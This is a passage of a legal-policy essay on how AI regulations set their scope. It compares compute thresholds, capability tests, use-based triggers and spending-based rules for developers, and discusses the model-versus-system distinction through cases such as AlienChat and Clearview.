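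By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter (weight or bias) and training token, a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, about the size of Llama 3.1 70B, takes:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

This model is general-purpose but falls short of the systemic-risk presumption. Training it on another 8.8 trillion tokens would take it over.

American states set a higher compute threshold. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) reports that California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers "frontier models" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the New York and Illinois laws as very similar in scope. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues,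 2026). At the federal level, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes combining the same compute threshold with a spending test in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*.

| Rule | Trigger | The model at 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose model | More than 10²³ operations, and able to generate language, or images or video from text | Covered |
| AI Act, presumed systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ operations | Not covered |
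| California and Illinois, frontier model | More than 10²⁶ operations | Not covered, by a factor of about 16 |
| ARI's federal proposal | At least 10²⁶ operations, and $100 million spent on training models in the past year | Not covered |

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ today, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany were already pressing for a higher EU threshold in July 2025. The European Commission can change the number without a new law. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the Commission had not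 committed to doing so, although tens of models were about to pass 10²⁵. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year but can only recommend changes, according to the National Law Review. A drafter who chooses this trigger should therefore decide who may change the number and how quickly.

### What goes into the total

The European Commission also lets developers estimate computation from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Meta reported seven million chip-hours for Llama 3.1 70B. At a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, that comes to 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the chips averaged 25 percent of their peak, and about 10²⁵, the threshold, if they averaged 40 percent. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30 percent, so a developer could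 honestly report 8 × 10²⁴ for a model that took 1.04 × 10²⁵.

Work done after the main training run can matter more than measurement error. Many developers now have a model write large numbers of answers, keep the best and train on those. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, a third of the cost of training on it. Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model generates 25 trillion tokens and trains on the best tenth:

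| Stage | Operations |
|---|---|
| Main training run | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Generating 25 trillion tokens | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Training on the best 2.5 trillion | 1.05 × 10²⁴ |
| Total | 1.09 × 10²⁵ |

The total is over the threshold only because the Commission counts the discarded text. Without it, the total would be 7.7 × 10²⁴. California's definition, as Orrick summarises it, includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but has no comparable instruction about discarded text.

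Developers can use the exclusions to stay below the threshold. The Commission leaves out computation spent on synthetic data that is publicly accessible, so publishing the generated text could take 3.5 × 10²⁴ off the total. It also leaves out the training of a "parent" model whose answers a smaller model learns to imitate. A company could therefore train a huge parent, keep it in-house and sell only the smaller model. However, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns that models a company never releases may still fall under the Act. The Commission's guidelines cover a model used internally if that use is essential to a service for others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU.

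Computation spent answering users does not count. If the 70-billion-parameter model generated a trillion tokens a day, it would use as much computation in 45 days as its main training run did, and the estimate would stay at 6.3 × 10²⁴. This omission became important in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, though its training computation was almost certainly below 10²⁶. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators stand to lose advance warning of what new models can do. While progress came mainly from bigger training runs, they could track the chips and energy involved and roughly predict the next model's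 abilities.

Companies that modify someone else's model need a separate rule. In the Commission's view, such a company becomes the provider of a new model if its changes use more than a third of the original training computation. For the model above, that means training on more than five trillion tokens. A company that turns the model into a companion chatbot would use a tiny fraction of that. Sun and colleagues note that a little fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, so the one-third rule can miss a dangerous change. It can also apply to a harmless one. If the company neither knows nor can estimate the original figure, the threshold falls to a third of 10²³ operations, or about 79 billion tokens for a model of this size. A developer that doesn't disclose its training computation can therefore shift duties onto its customers.

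### A model's capabilities

A drafter worried about biological weapons could attach the rule to an ability, for example by covering any model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The rule would apply to a small model that learned this ability from a larger one, however little computation its training took.

The AI Act's systemic-risk category is based on capability, and computation only creates a presumption that a model belongs in it. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, describes the Act as regulating general-purpose models "according to their capabilities". A provider whose model exceeds the 10²⁵ threshold can use benchmark results or forecasts to argue that it is far behind the most advanced models. The provider cannot argue that safeguards make a capable model safe, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to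 manage a risk the model still poses. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models. This keeps the category small, but it is a strange way to identify dangerous models. A model that could help someone make a virus last year can still do so after a better model appears, yet its provider may now have a good argument that it no longer belongs in the category.

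An absolute standard needs a test, and the result depends on how the tester runs it. Suppose a rule covers models that solve at least 60 of 100 laboratory problems, and a model has a 30 percent chance of solving each one on a single try. It would solve about 30, so the rule would not apply. If the tester allows five independent tries at each problem, the model's chance of solving each one rises to 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. It would then solve about 83, and the rule would apply. The drafter has to specify the number of tries, the time allowed and the tools available, and should base them on what a determined user would have.

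Ball and Ramakrishnan's main objection to this trigger is that it gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because finding one brings new duties. Such abilities may also emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, so a rule that waits for a test result can take effect too late to prevent theft of the weights. Their objection is convincing against a rule that leaves testing to the developer's discretion, but much weaker if a low computation threshold makes testing compulsory and the results decide only what the developer must do next. ARI expects to move in this direction, starting with computation and replacing it with a definition based on capabilities once a workable one exists.

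### A system's use

The amount of computation used to train a small, specialised system does not indicate how dangerous it is. Training a heartbeat monitoring network with a million weights on a billion measurements would take roughly 6 × 10¹⁵ operations. That is less than a billionth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold, but a missed alarm can still kill a patient. A rule triggered by use, like the AI Act's high-risk route, covers the heartbeat network but not a music recommender. Regulators can apply such a rule by reading manuals and advertisements, but companies try to avoid it by stating that their system is not intended for the regulated use.

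It is hard to decide how much of an activity a rule should cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that made decisions with a material effect on someone's access to things like jobs, insurance or health care. Its definition of "decision" included the smaller choices leading up to the final one. A small business might have needed an assessment to advertise a job on social media, because the platform's algorithm chose who saw the advertisement, or to use a chatbot to help write the job description.

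A drafter can limit this problem by naming the final decision, such as rejecting an applicant, and covering earlier steps only if they remove people from consideration. But some risks don't depend on how a system is used. Before it has any customers, a developer may fail to secure its model's weights, or may train a model that deceives its testers. Users would have little chance of detecting such deception, so a rule against it should apply to developers instead.

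### The developer as an organisation

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers as organisations, much as American law regulates banks. They think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers, because a failure inside a bank can make a sound product risky overnight, while a drug stays the same after it leaves the factory. Their sample text covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. A regulator can tell from a company's accounts whether it qualifies, without having to decide whether an update created a new model.

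This trigger also covers dangers that no single model presents. Suppose a developer has one model that can carry out long plans but contains no knowledge of dangerous viruses, and a weaker model that does contain it. Tests of each model alone might reveal nothing alarming, though someone inside the company could combine the two. Rules for the organisation can address access to both models, staff vetting and the protection of research secrets.

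A company could try to stay under the $1 billion limit by splitting its spending among affiliates, for example by having three of them spend $400 million each. Lawmakers can prevent this by combining the totals of all companies under common control, as banking law often does. SB 53 does this for revenue, placing its heaviest duties on frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, have revenue above $500 million a year. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists the increase in this threshold from $100 million among the changes made in response to the bill's opponents.

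Revenue and spending tests can cover different companies. A new laboratory that spends $2 billion of its investors' money and sells nothing would meet the Ball and Ramakrishnan test but fall outside California's upper tier. Spending is the better measure for a rule about risky research.

A rule for the largest developers still leaves out small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such a rule will not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and they offer no good answer. The rule also misses ordinary harm. A company with 20 employees that licenses a model and sells a companion chatbot to teenagers would spend too little to qualify, and it would probably not train any model using close to 10²⁶ operations. To protect those teenagers, a legislature would need a rule about the use, such as offering a companion chatbot to minors.

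The triggers work better in combination. For frontier models, regulators could sensibly use spending or computation to decide who must secure their weights and run tests, then use the test results to decide which further precautions apply. Rules about use can also apply, whoever made the system. The heartbeat detector would then be subject to medical rules but not frontier rules, and its maker would not need to count operations.

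### Which part of the product the rule covers

Whatever triggers it, a rule must also specify whether its duties concern the model or the whole system. Existing definitions are weakest on this point. Sun and colleagues' review found 83 definitions of an AI system but only 43 of an AI model.

They trace much of the confusion to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose wording influenced the AI Act. In 2019 the OECD described a model as a representation of a system's surroundings, as a map represents a city. By 2024 it also described a model as the component that turns inputs into outputs. The older meaning suits a weather model but is awkward for a chatbot, because it is unclear what its model represents.

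Sun and colleagues define the trained model separately from the parts around it, which helps show who can change each part. They apply these definitions to three disputes.

- **AlienChat:** In September 2025 a court in Shanghai convicted the two developers of this companion app of producing obscene materials for profit. The developers argued that the language model they had licensed could already write such text. The court looked instead at their system prompts, safety settings and overall design. They had shaped the system without touching the model, so Sun and colleagues reach the same result. The developers have appealed.
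- **ChatGPT in Italy:** In 2023 the Italian data protection authority restricted the service, partly over personal data that OpenAI had used in training. OpenAI restored it after giving users more information and more rights. Those changes concerned the system, while the disputed data had already influenced the weights. OpenAI controlled both, but if one company had supplied the model and another the service, an order to the service company might have been impossible to obey in full.
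- **Clearview AI:** This company matches photographs of faces against a database that held more than 50 billion images by 2024. A 2022 settlement in the United States restricted access to the database but let Clearview go on selling the recognition algorithm without it. Regulators in Europe, Canada and Australia objected to the whole process, from collecting the pictures to turning faces into searchable numbers.

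The Clearview settlement illustrates the risk of naming only one part of a system. The restriction covers Clearview's own database, so a buyer of the algorithm could, in principle, build a new one. A drafter who wants to prevent identification without consent should prohibit the identification itself.

Sun and colleagues' boundary allows a trained filter to count as part of the model, but not a hand-written one. A duty to test "the model" could therefore cover only the trained filter, although both do the same job. For cases like this, they suggest keeping the technical term as it is and extending the rule explicitly, for example to "the model and any safety filter supplied with it". They also accept that their definitions do not settle when a modified model becomes a new one.

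### Whether every law needs the same description

The same heartbeat detector can contain a computer program under patent law, be a medical device under safety law and be a product under liability law. Its weights might count as speech when a university publishes them. The classifications differ because the laws have different purposes. Whether a network solves a technical problem helps decide if its inventor deserves a patent, but is of little help in deciding whether a patient could rely on the alarm. The European Commission takes this view of its own guidelines on general-purpose models, stating that they do not apply to other EU laws, including those on liability.

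*Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), by the law professor Ryan Calo, gives a reason to expect descriptions to change with the setting, which is that robots combine software with a body that can injure people. Judges had often been lenient towards software makers when a fault caused only a loss of data or money, and Calo expected this leniency to be harder to sustain once software could cause physical injury. Embodiment is a good reason to treat a network in a surgical robot differently from the same network in a game. But it is a poor trigger for a rule by itself, because a companion chatbot has no body and can still do serious harm. Calo partly anticipated this problem by also stressing that people respond to robots as if they were social beings.

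In *You Might Be a Robot* (2020), Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley argue that there may be no right definition of a robot or of AI, because any wording soon covers too much or too little. American vehicle safety standards, for instance, assumed a human driver, which could have excluded safer automated drivers. They advise lawmakers to "regulate verbs, not nouns", meaning conduct instead of things. They would let courts decide case by case when a law has to separate robots from everything else, and have regulators write a temporary definition when a law needs one.

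That advice works well for harm that has already happened, since a court can ask what the detector did and what its maker promised. It works less well for duties that start before training, because a developer needs to know in advance whether it must file a safety plan. A threshold of "more than 10²⁶ operations" is crude, but a developer can use it to find out. Such a threshold still follows the advice about temporary definitions if a regulator can revise it.

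The main worry about letting descriptions vary is that companies will exploit the differences, for example by calling a model technical to win a patent and then calling it mere information to avoid liability. But such descriptions don't always contradict each other. A chatbot company may patent a way of compressing weights and later argue in a lawsuit that a reply about grief is an idea and not a product. Both descriptions could be correct, because the patent concerns how a computer stores numbers and the lawsuit concerns what a user read.

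The heartbeat detector's maker would have a harder time reconciling its descriptions. Suppose it tells a patent office that its network reliably finds irregular beats in a wrist sensor's noisy signal. Then, after a missed alarm, it tells a court that the device only displays information and that nobody should have relied on it. These accounts of what the network is good for conflict, even under different legal categories.

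A single legal definition of AI would not prevent a company from making conflicting statements about its system, because the conflict is about facts. Courts can already compare a company's statements, and American judges sometimes stop a party that won with one position from taking the opposite one later, although that doctrine may not cover everything said to a patent office. The AI Act already bases a system's intended purpose on the provider's public statements and technical documentation, and a new rule could make the comparison routine by adding patent applications to these sources. Patent offices publish most applications 18 months after filing, so regulators could find them easily.

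Such statements should count as evidence, but not as conclusive evidence. Patent lawyers describe inventions broadly to stop competitors from working around them, and a remark that a network "may also" help diagnose depression does not mean that the finished product does. A specific performance claim supported by test results deserves much more weight.

When laws describe AI systems differently, they can also leave gaps, which may do more damage than inconsistent companies do. A companion chatbot could fall outside the high-risk rules because companionship is not a listed use, outside the frontier rules because its maker is small, and outside product liability in an American state where judges regard its replies as ideas. Each exclusion might be reasonable by itself. Before adding another, a drafter should check which law would still apply to a realistic injury, such as a teenager harmed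 after months of conversation.
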